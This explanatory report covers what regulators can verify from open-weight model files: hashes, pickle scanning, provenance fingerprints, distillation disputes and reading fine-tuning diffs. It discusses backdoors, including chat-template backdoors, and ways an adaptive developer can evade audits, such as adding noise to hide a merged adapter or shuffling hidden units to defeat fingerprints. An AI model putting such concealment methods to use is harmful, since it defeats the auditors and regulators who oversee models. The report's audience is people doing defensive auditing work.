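# What Regulators and Third Parties Can Verify from Released Model Weights Alone

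## What an auditor has when only the weights are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets their values, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. A regulator, customer or independent researcher who downloads one can read every weight and run the model without asking for permission, but most releases leave out the training data and much of the training method.

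When only a model's weights are released, outsiders want to know whether it descends from another company's model, whether later training changed it in ways nobody announced, and whether someone planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Buyers and governments also ask how capable the model could become in skilled hands and whether the developer's account of the training data is true. The weights provide good evidence on only some of these questions.

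Released weights come with less and less other evidence. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) also found that open weights are plentiful, while releases of data and methodology are much rarer.

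### The contents of a release

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, is a typical example. A copy on Hugging Face has 64 weight files and a configuration file that records the architecture, such as the number and width of the model's layers. It also includes a licence, a long description of the model, several Python files, and a chat template, a short program that formats a conversation the way the model expects. A working release needs a tokenizer as well, which splits text into units the model can process. The Kimi folder contains benchmark scores, such as 96.4 on a 2026 mathematics competition, but these are the developer's figures, because the score files list the model's own description as their source.

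Moonshot AI's newer model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its description page, *Kimi K3*. The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, which fits the 4-bit number format that the description page declares. An auditor can store a file of that size cheaply but needs data-centre hardware to run the model, which is one reason to ask how much an auditor can learn without running it.

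Some developers publish both the finished model and its base model, which is the version before the later training that turned it into a product. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), a public database of what developers disclose, lists DeepSeek-V3-Base as the base model for DeepSeek R1, "unspecified" for OpenAI's GPT OSS, and a guess with a question mark for MiniMax-M2.5. Its entry for an earlier Moonshot model, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), records no base model weights and a code repository that contains no code. Uploaders on Hugging Face can declare a parent model in a tag, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) used these tags to count derivatives. An auditor still needs to check the tags because they are the uploaders' own claims.

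What is missing is everything upstream: the data, the training code, the logs of the run and, usually, the intermediate versions. Documentation fills little of the gap. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025. Four had no mention of selecting training data for safety, and only the GPT OSS reports covered tests of what the model can do after hostile retraining. (Silence in a report does not prove that a developer skipped the work, as the same paper points out.)

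### How the numbers are arranged

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kimi K2.6 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Its first large matrix is a lookup table with one row per token. Each row is a vector, or list, of 7,168 numbers, so the table contains more than 1.1 billion weights. The model looks up each token's vector before doing any other computation.

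Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. In the standard design a layer adds something to the vector and leaves what was there in place. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a small model of this kind and write the two steps of each layer as follows:

h = x + Attention(RMSNorm(x))

h_out = h + MLP(RMSNorm(h))

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and RMSNorm rescales it. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running total of x and these outputs the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

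Most of the large matrices either take their input from the residual stream or add their output to it. So if one matrix responds strongly to an unusual direction in the stream (a particular pattern across the 7,168 entries), an auditor can look for other matrices that add output along the same direction. But the file labels its matrices only by position, such as the attention output of layer 12, and doesn't mark which numbers store knowledge of French or an instruction to misbehave.

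### Fine-tuning and the weight difference

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model by changing its weights. When the auditor has both the suspect model and a reference model, meaning a trusted model to compare it with, the change is a matter of subtraction, matrix by matrix:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

This works only if the two models' matrices have the same shape. If one copy is in a 4-bit format and the other in a 16-bit format, ΔW contains rounding differences as well as the changes from training.

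Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry in a weight matrix, and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer numbers by storing the change as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than the full matrix. A developer can publish these two matrices, called an adapter, as a separate small file, or add BA to the base matrix and publish only the sum, which looks like any other full-sized matrix.

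The singular value decomposition can expose such a merged adapter. It breaks any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called the singular value. The piece multiplies the incoming vector's component along v by σ and adds the result to the output along u. By convention, the strongest piece comes first. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with non-zero strength. For the merged adapter in the example, at most 16 of the 4,096 singular values are non-zero, apart from rounding error. After ordinary fine-tuning, all 4,096 are usually non-zero, though a few may be much larger than the rest.

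Two short computations can show that somebody made a compact change, how large it was and which layers contain it. They do not show which texts trigger it, because that requires interpreting the directions, which is much harder than subtraction.

### Four levels of access

How much a test can establish depends on what the auditor holds and does. Four levels cover the methods in use:

| Level | What the auditor has or does | What becomes possible |
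| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The suspect's weights alone, read without running the model (static reading) | Counting parameters, searching for unusual matrices |
| 2 | The weights plus a trusted reference model | Computing ΔW, testing for shared ancestry |
| 3 | Also runs the suspect on ordinary text | Recording outputs and the internal vectors behind them |
| 4 | Also tests with inputs designed to draw out hidden behaviour, or trains the model further | Hunting for triggers, measuring abilities after retraining |

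Levels 1 and 2 cover what an auditor can establish from the weights alone. Levels 3 and 4 matter mainly as a comparison, because they show what an auditor could establish with more access and more work. Some of the methods at those two levels use a reference model.

An auditor with an open-weight model can move from level 1 to level 4 without anyone's permission, limited only by money, hardware and skill. Casper and colleagues estimate that Hugging Face may receive thousands of new models in a day, and no regulator could give each one weeks of expert attention. A quick static test would therefore be valuable even if it were much weaker than a full investigation. Level 2 also requires a trustworthy reference model, because any backdoor that was already in the base model and hasn't changed since cancels out in the subtraction.

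These levels do not match the more common division into black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades access by how much of the model an evaluator can see, from only its outputs (black-box) to all of its internals (white-box). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations of AI systems after an incident, also counts the training data and pipeline as part of white-box access. By that stricter definition, someone who has downloaded a model has only part of what a white-box investigator needs.

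### What an auditor can settle at once

An auditor can verify a few facts without statistics, including whether a file is the one the developer published. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and changing a single bit produces a different fingerprint. A digital signature ties the fingerprint to whoever holds a particular secret key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that lists the hash of every file in a release and signs the whole list, so a swapped configuration file is as easy to catch as a swapped weight file.

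An auditor can find the architecture and parameter count almost as quickly. Many current releases use the safetensors file format. According to Docs.rs' *safetensors*, the first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists the name, number type and shape of each matrix. The auditor can calculate the parameter count without loading the model by multiplying each matrix's dimensions and adding the results, though packed low-precision formats need a conversion first.

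An auditor can also check whether the weight file carries executable code. A file in the older pickle format can run arbitrary commands on the computer that opens it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a scanner that reads the instructions in such a file without executing them, and warns that the scan is not foolproof. Safetensors files avoid this problem because they hold only a header and raw numbers, as PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside security review found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

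A release can contain code even when its weight files do not. Kimi K2.6 ships with Python files, and its chat template is a program that runs every time somebody uses the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* shows that an altered template can implant a backdoor without any change to the weights. The Python files and the template are ordinary programs of modest length, so a competent reviewer can read them.

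Hashes and signatures don't show how a model behaves. A matching hash shows only that two files are identical, so if the developer trained in a backdoor, or introduced one unknowingly through poisoned data, the published hash and signature will both match the backdoored model. Hugging Face likewise warns that a signature on an upload guarantees where the file came from but not that it is safe. A mismatch is hardly more informative about behaviour, because rounding one weight in its last digit changes the hash but leaves the outputs practically unchanged.

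An analyst who distrusts a conventional program can take it apart and work out what it does. Semgrep, a company that sells code-security tools, argues in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that model weights offer no such fallback. The article somewhat overstates how well reverse engineering works, since it is slow and often incomplete. The contrast still holds, because a disassembled program consists of instructions whose meaning is known, and a weight matrix does not.

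### What it means to verify something

Apart from checks of hashes and file headers, nearly every test of a model gives a statistical result, so a claim that something is "verified" needs an error rate. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that a test wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of bad models that it misses. A test can have a low false positive rate simply because it flags almost nothing.

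Many ancestry tests report a p-value. If a test measures how similar two models are, the p-value is the probability that two unrelated models would be at least that similar. A p-value of 0.001 means that one unrelated pair in a thousand would score that high by chance. It is not the probability that the models are unrelated, and it is accurate only if the test's assumptions about unrelated models are correct. When they are, an auditor who flags every pair with a p-value below 0.01 will wrongly flag about 1% of the unrelated pairs.

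Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large collection of models. Take the 851,000 models in the study by Longpre and colleagues and assume, for illustration, that one in a thousand has a backdoor. A test that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would find about 766 of the 851 bad models and raise about 8,500 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Published experiments are often too small to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate. A test that raises no false alarms on 100 clean models could still have a true rate of nearly 3%.

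Error rates also depend on who made the models. An adaptive attacker knows the auditor's test and shapes the model to pass it. If auditors look for changes of rank 16, the attacker can add a little random noise to the whole matrix, so that the 4,080 singular values that should have been zero no longer are. Casper and colleagues list deliberate concealment of ancestry as a problem that current provenance methods have not solved. A low error rate on models whose makers had nothing to hide may therefore not hold against an attacker who knows the test.

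Even a test with well-measured error rates is better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. If an auditor suspects a particular backdoor trigger, anyone with the hardware can run the model with and without it and see what changes. Others can repeat the test, regardless of how the auditor found the trigger. To show that a model has no backdoor, the auditor would have to make a claim about every possible input. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are about four quadrillion three-token sequences, and trying a million per second would take about 130 years. A trigger can also be longer than three tokens, or be a topic or situation instead of a fixed phrase.

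*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the same difficulty in audits of whole companies. A small omission, such as a disabled safety feature, can have large consequences, and it is hard to prove that there are no such omissions. The paper's proposed remedies include rewards for whistleblowers and an accounting of the computing power a company has used. Both rely on people and records inside the company, which a download of the weights does not include.

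## Tracing a model to the one it was derived from

A developer's software fills a new model's matrices with random numbers, which training then adjusts in many small steps. Two developers who use the same architecture, and even the same data, start from different random numbers, so their finished models may behave alike but have weights that barely resemble each other. The weights differ partly because a layer's hidden units, the intermediate values it computes between its first and last matrices, have no natural order. A unit that responds to French text could be number 12 in one model and number 9,000 in another.

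Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so each unit keeps its position and nearly the same weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two proportional lists of numbers and near 0 for two unrelated ones. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Fine-tuned models that share a base typically score 0.99 or more against each other.

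A raw similarity score comes without an error rate, so an auditor who suspects hidden copying also needs to know how often two unrelated models would score as high by chance.

### A test for shared ancestry

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test that answers this question. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the evidence has to overturn, is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent:

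H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

Here θ₁ is all the weights of the reference model and θ₂ is all the weights of the suspect model. Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random, so two models whose starting weights were drawn separately count as independent even if they were trained on identical data.

To reject the hypothesis that two models were trained independently, an auditor has to know how similar independently trained models usually are. Training a hundred new models to find out would be very expensive. Zhu and colleagues instead make cheaper substitutes by shuffling the reference model's hidden units, which rearranges its weights without changing its behaviour.

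Most current language models use a gated MLP, a version of the MLP step with three matrices:

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

G and U each turn the incoming vector x into a list of hidden values, one per unit. The function σ acts on each value separately, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and D turns the result back into a vector for the residual stream. Now let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list without changing its entries. Replace G with PG, U with PU and D with DPᵀ. The new function is

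DPᵀ(σ(PGx) ⊙ PUx) = DPᵀP(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

The first step holds because σ and ⊙ apply the same operation to every entry, so reordering the entries before or after them gives the same result. The second step holds because Pᵀ undoes P.

Training is as likely to produce a shuffled copy of the reference model, with the same units in a different order, as the original. The usual random starting numbers follow the same distribution for every unit, and the common training algorithms update each unit by the same rule whatever its position. If the suspect model is independent of the reference model, it should therefore resemble the original no more than it resembles the shuffled copies.

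Suppose an auditor makes 99 shuffled copies and measures how similar the suspect is to the original and to each copy. That gives 100 scores. If the models are independent, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the highest, and the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the original) / (99 + 1)

With 99 copies, p is 5/100, or 0.05, if four of them score as high as the original. If none does, p is 0.01, the lowest possible value however strong the resemblance. Zhu and colleagues ran this version with that many copies and got a p of exactly 0.01 when they compared Llama 2 with its descendants. Getting p down to one in a million would take 999,999 copies, each with its own comparison of billions of weights.

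Their faster version needs no copies. The auditor takes the matrix U from the same layer of both models, where each row belongs to one hidden unit, and pairs every row of one with a row of the other to maximize the total cosine similarity. In related models, row 1 tends to pair with row 1 and row 2 with row 2, while in independent models the pairing is a random shuffle. A rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows the original order, and its distribution for random shuffles is known, so it converts directly into a p-value.

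Each layer gives a separate p-value. The auditor can combine these with a standard formula, Fisher's method, because the hidden units of one layer can change order without affecting another layer. If 32 layers each gave a p-value of 0.05, the combined p-value would be less than one in a trillion.

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all of them. The faster version gave these pairs p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for a computer's usual number format, but gave 0.60 for Llama 2 and the original Llama, and 0.36 for Llama 2 and Amber, an independent model of the same design.

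The test linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2, from which it was derived. The p-value was too small to represent, even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 70B has the same shape, but its p-value was 0.571, which is no evidence of a link.

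Similar training did not cause false matches in the tests. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data, and compared them at four points up to 18 billion tokens. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unsurprising among that many.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on how the developer trained the reference model and doesn't require trusting the suspect model's maker. However, that maker can evade the fast test by shuffling the suspect model's hidden units before release.

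### Models whose units are out of order

Zhu and colleagues' second test works even if the suspect's units have been reordered. It relies on same-numbered rows of G and U belonging to the same hidden unit. The auditor runs both models on ordinary text, records the values that G and U produce for each unit, and pairs up the two models' units twice, once from the G values and once from the U values. The test measures only how well the two pairings agree. If somebody copied a model and moved unit 1 to position 500, both pairings will link unit 1 to unit 500. In unrelated models, the pairings should agree only by chance.

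This test requires level 3 access because the auditor has to run the models. Its result is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one in practice. Results for 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, while those for every related pair were practically zero. Zhu and colleagues also took Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, and replaced each of its 32 MLPs in turn with one trained from scratch to imitate it. The test still linked the retrained layers to Llama 2.

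The same test can compare models of different sizes, one layer at a time. Meta has stated that it made two small Llama 3.2 models by pruning (removing parts of) Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues worked out which of the larger model's 32 layers were used to make the 28 layers of the 3-billion-parameter version. In the first layer, they found that Meta had kept 8,192 of the 14,336 hidden units, taken from all over the layer.

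### Fingerprints from weights alone

Several groups have looked for a quantity that shuffling cannot change, so that an auditor could stay at level 2 and never run the models. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the matrices that lead into and out of a layer's hidden units. In a simple two-matrix MLP the shuffle cancels:

(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

All trained models of this kind have a similar pattern along the diagonal of the product, which would make unrelated models look related. Thakur and Khoury subtract this shared pattern and compare what remains. Compared with Llama 2, its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna scored 0.996. Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independent models of the same shape all scored below 0.001. When they shuffled the hidden units of four public fine-tuned models, plain cosine similarity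 fell by more than 93%, but their score did not change.

The formal error rate is weak despite the large gap between 0.336 and 0.001. Thakur and Khoury estimate chance resemblance from seven real independent models, so their p-value cannot fall below 1/8, or 0.125. Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit because they can make as many shuffled copies as they like.

Cisco, the networking company, put several fingerprints into a free tool in April 2026. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit works in two stages. The first compares configuration files, and it can label two models related if their specifications are identical, before it loads any weights. That is poor evidence of copying on its own, since Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks and some developers deliberately reproduce another company's design. An auditor should treat a match at this stage as a reason to go on to the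 second, which compares five signals from the weights:

| Signal | What the kit compares |
| --- | --- |
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the vectors for different tokens lie in relation to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | The lengths of those vectors, which reflect how common each word was in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The small normalisation layers, which change little in fine-tuning |
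| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers |

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1 and classifies two models as related if the score is above 0.70. It also compares their tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score, because unrelated developers often use the same tokenizer. StableLM and Pythia, for example, share a tokenizer but no weights.

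On a benchmark of 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, the kit got 107 of the 111 right. In the four errors, a developer had changed the model drastically, either by distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer model of half the width or by rebuilding the vocabulary for a specialised field and continuing training. These seem to be related pairs that the kit missed. If so, it raised no false alarms, but 56 unrelated pairs are too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 5%.

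To run quickly, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model over the internet, always from the same positions in each matrix, and compares the sample with 37 base models. In a test on public releases, it identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models and produced no false positives among 107 unrelated pairings. It can also return no verdict, because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy.

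### Nemotron and Qwen

Chang, Shah and colleagues at Cisco (2026) then asked, in *Models don't have passports*, whether a model's ancestry can still be detected when one company builds on another's weights and releases the result under its own name. They studied Nemotron, a family of models from the American chip company NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's documentation, some Nemotron models started from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own base models.

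Chang and colleagues used the kit's weight signals to find the 15 models most similar to each Nemotron model in a catalogue of 184, then counted how many were Qwen models. A second company, VAIL, fingerprinted models by running each one on fixed inputs and analysing its output scores. It then counted the Qwen models among each Nemotron model's 100 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 1,159.

| Documented base | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour (VAIL) |
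| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the documented order. Chang and colleagues checked this by reassigning the group labels at random 100,000 times. The p-values were 0.00002 for behaviour and 0.00001 for the weights, the lowest possible with that many reassignments.

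The result applies to groups of models, and using it on a single model would be a mistake. A share of 20.9% means about three Qwen models among 15 neighbours, compared with about two by chance. Individual models ranged from 7% to 33%, whether their base was Qwen or NVIDIA's own. An auditor who suspects a particular parent would learn far more by comparing the two models directly.

In the middle row, NVIDIA's own models have no more Qwen neighbours than expected by chance when compared by weights, but more than expected when compared by behaviour. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave like Qwen without inheriting any weights. Chang and colleagues suggest this kind of influence as one possible explanation, though they could not rule out that the result comes from differences between the two catalogues and methods.

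The study gives regulators reason not to infer a model's technical origin from its publisher's country, because an American release can contain Chinese base weights and vice versa.

### The dispute over Pangu

A well-known dispute over copied weights began on July 4, 2025, when an anonymous group, HonestAGI, posted an analysis of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the group reported an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that it had developed and trained the model independently and had not continued training another company's model.

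HonestAGI measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer of the two models and compared the resulting layer-by-layer curves, which had a correlation of 0.927. That is high, since Bin Adil and Aamir give the usual range for unrelated pairs as roughly 0.3 to 0.7. But this range also shows that curves from unrelated models often resemble each other somewhat. Each curve has only one point per layer and discards nearly everything else in the matrices.

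*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models, including pairs from the same series but of different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Curves of this type gave high scores to models with a shared base, but the scores of same-series pairs overlapped with those of unrelated pairs. The paper's own measure, also a curve across layers, gave same-series pairs intermediate scores, which separated them better from unrelated pairs. A similar design and training recipe can therefore produce similar curves, even in models that do not share a base.

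According to zhangxinyue (2025) in the Chinese outlet TMTPost, HonestAGI's post also cited a line left in Huawei's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The line suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but not necessarily its weights. HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that no neutral party could rerun the analysis while the press was covering the dispute.

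The 0.927 is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't proof. A stronger test would look for matching individual hidden units or layers, as Zhu and colleagues did for pruned models. Volunteers have reached clearer answers in other cases. In September 2024, they subtracted the weights of Reflection-70B, which its makers had promoted as a breakthrough, from those of other models and found that the results did not match the makers' account.

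### Tests that need only a model's outputs

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may never release the weights, so investigators have to work from the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the suspect and its possible parent the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. They also compare the suspect with each of a set of unrelated control models in this way. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that it is a descendant.

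On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, this test found 80–90% of the related pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were related. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and Nikolić and colleagues did not address developers who deliberately alter their models' outputs.

Models can also give similar answers because their training data is similar. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. In their Llama experiments, Zhu and colleagues likewise found that the outputs of two unrelated models were closer to Llama 2's than those of its descendant, Code Llama.

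Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by using the order of the training data. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than early ones, and fine-tuning does not erase the pattern. The test asks the suspect how probable it finds each example xᵢ from the original model's training data, and correlates the answers with the position tᵢ at which the example appeared:

ρ(log q(xᵢ), tᵢ)

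Here q is the probability that the suspect model assigns and ρ is the rank correlation. The original developer shuffled the data at random, so an unrelated model could match that order only by chance, and the p-value is exact, as in Zhu and colleagues' first test. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data.

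The method can even work on text of unknown origin, such as posts from a suspected bot. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the developer retrains the last part of the original model several times on reshuffled data. Without retraining, the test needs several hundred thousand tokens.

The test requires the original developer's data in its original order, which few open-weight developers publish. Meta could run the test on a suspected copy of Llama, but a regulator could do so only with Meta's help. Some developers plant a secret mark in a model before release, including marks with a cryptographic proof of ownership, but this doesn't help with models that are already public.

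### How ancestry becomes hard to see

Further training weakens the evidence slowly. Zhu and colleagues could still detect Llemma's ancestry after 750 billion tokens of further training, and Code Llama's score of 0.336 was still far above those of unrelated models. A subtler problem is that a test may respond to the training data instead of the ancestry. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes an experiment in which a true descendant and a model from a different base both continued training on the same new text. Results from existing fingerprints depended largely on how similar the new text was to the old. A fingerprint derived from the random starting weights identified the true descendant whether the new text was children's stories or computer code.

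Pruned models can still be traced when whole units survive, as with Llama 3.2. Thakur and Khoury also set 85% of the weights in small test networks to zero, and every descendant still scored at least 0.58, while no unrelated network scored above 0.20. Cisco's errors show that a comparison can still fail if the number of layers and the width are reduced drastically enough.

Merging creates a model with several parents. Developers commonly do it by averaging the weights of models that share a base, which makes the mixture recoverable in principle. If y is a sample of the merged model's weights, x₀ the same sample from the base and xᵢ the sample from parent i, then

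y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

The auditor solves for β, the share each parent contributed to the merge, after subtracting the base model's weights. Without that subtraction, the parents are too alike to tell apart. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the published shares of one merge to within 0.011. Their method is less conclusive when a developer fine-tunes the model after merging. On a scale where an exact merge scores 1, such a model scores about 0.4, and a fine-tuned model that was never merged can reach 0.25.

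Deliberate disguise is a more serious problem. Zhu and colleagues showed that some changes to the weights defeat an earlier fingerprint without altering what the model does. Their own robust test withstood every change they tried, but they acknowledge that nobody can list all the changes that would leave a model's outputs intact. Thakur and Khoury attacked their own score on small networks. A network lost only 1.5% of its usefulness when they lowered the score to the level of unrelated models, and 12% when they pushed it reliably lower. Whether a large language model would lose more or less is unknown. A match is therefore much better evidence than a failure to match, which could mean that the models are unrelated or that someone has hidden the connection.

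Even a certain match between two models does not show which was derived from the other. Most of these scores are the same whichever model comes first, so they cannot distinguish parent from child, or a parent-child pair from two siblings with a common ancestor. Auditors usually determine the direction from release dates and documentation, as Chang and colleagues did for Nemotron. If two companies release related models in the same month and each accuses the other of copying, the match alone will not settle the dispute.

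### Distillation leaves no inherited weights

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer collects the teacher's answers, often through a paid service, and uses them as training text. Because only text passes between the two, if the student's weights start from their own random values, its hidden units have no connection with the teacher's, however closely it imitates the teacher's answers.

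Thakur and Khoury confirmed this on small language models. Distilled students scored an average of 0.002 against their teachers, and independent models scored 0.003. Zhu and colleagues' definition likewise counts a distilled student as independent. Cisco's definition of provenance does include formal distillation, though it excludes training on another model's synthetic data alone. Two auditors could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a student "derives" from its teacher. (A developer can also start the student from part of the teacher's weights, and then there is something to find.)

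This gap matters in the largest current dispute over copying. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models. According to their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which they reached through cloud providers, shared subscriptions and a grey market of proxy services. The agencies also name Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a teacher of Moonshot's Kimi K3, among other pairs.

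Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* notes that Anthropic and a White House official had made similar accusations earlier in the year. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had called an earlier White House memo on the subject "pure slander". The advisory dates DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

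Kimi K3's public weights do not help settle the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude. Outsiders cannot compare them with Claude's weights, which Anthropic has not published. Anthropic could make the comparison privately, but one would expect it to find no shared ancestry whether or not the accusation is true. The advisory's list of Moonshot's teachers includes one open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b. An auditor could already test Kimi against that model, but a negative result would be just as uninformative.

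Similar behaviour is at best a clue to distillation, because two models can also learn the same habits from the same public text. The direct evidence is in account records, payments and request logs, which the American companies and their cloud providers hold.

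## Reading what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who knows which base model a release was trained from can subtract the base model's weights from the released weights to get the total change made by later training. This change consists of billions of small numbers, from which the auditor has to work out what the model learned.

Knowing where the weights changed is little help to an auditor, because the post-training that commercial developers use to turn a base model into a chat assistant alters almost everything. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared finished models with their bases and found that all 291 weight arrays in Llama 3.1 8B had changed, as had 337 of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B. The changes were small, and matching layers had a cosine similarity above 0.99 in all eight comparisons. An auditor will therefore rarely find a single altered matrix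 to investigate and has to interpret the content of the changes instead.

### From weights to words

The auditor starts with the two matrices in each layer that add to the residual stream, one at the end of the attention step and one at the end of the MLP. For each matrix, the auditor computes ΔW and its singular value decomposition. The first few output directions u are the strongest additions that fine-tuning made to the layer's output. Each direction is a list of thousands of numbers, so the auditor needs a way to turn it into words.

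The simplest is the logit lens. It takes the last matrix of the model, W_U, which normally converts the residual stream into a score for every token, and applies it directly to u:

s(u) = W_U norm(u)

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before W_U. Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked list. The decomposition does not fix the sign of u, since σuvᵀ and σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ are the same matrix, so the auditor has to read two lists per direction, one for u and one for −u.

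The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the model as if the remaining layers would leave it alone. In fact they rotate, amplify and mix it. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this. It measures how a small nudge to the residual stream at layer ℓ changes the stream at the last layer:

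J_ℓ = average of Σ ∂h_last(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The sum covers the position t of the nudge and every later position t′, and the average covers many positions in ordinary text. This gives one square matrix, J_ℓ, per layer. The auditor multiplies u by J_ℓ and then applies W_U as before.

A toy example shows the difference. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, the vocabulary has three words, and the strongest direction in ΔW is u = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also the later layers double the first number and halve the second, so J_ℓu = (1.2, 0.4).

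| Word | Its row in W_U | Logit lens, u | Logit lens, −u | Jacobian lens, u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| whale | (1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| table | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| sorry | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | 0.6 | −1.2 |

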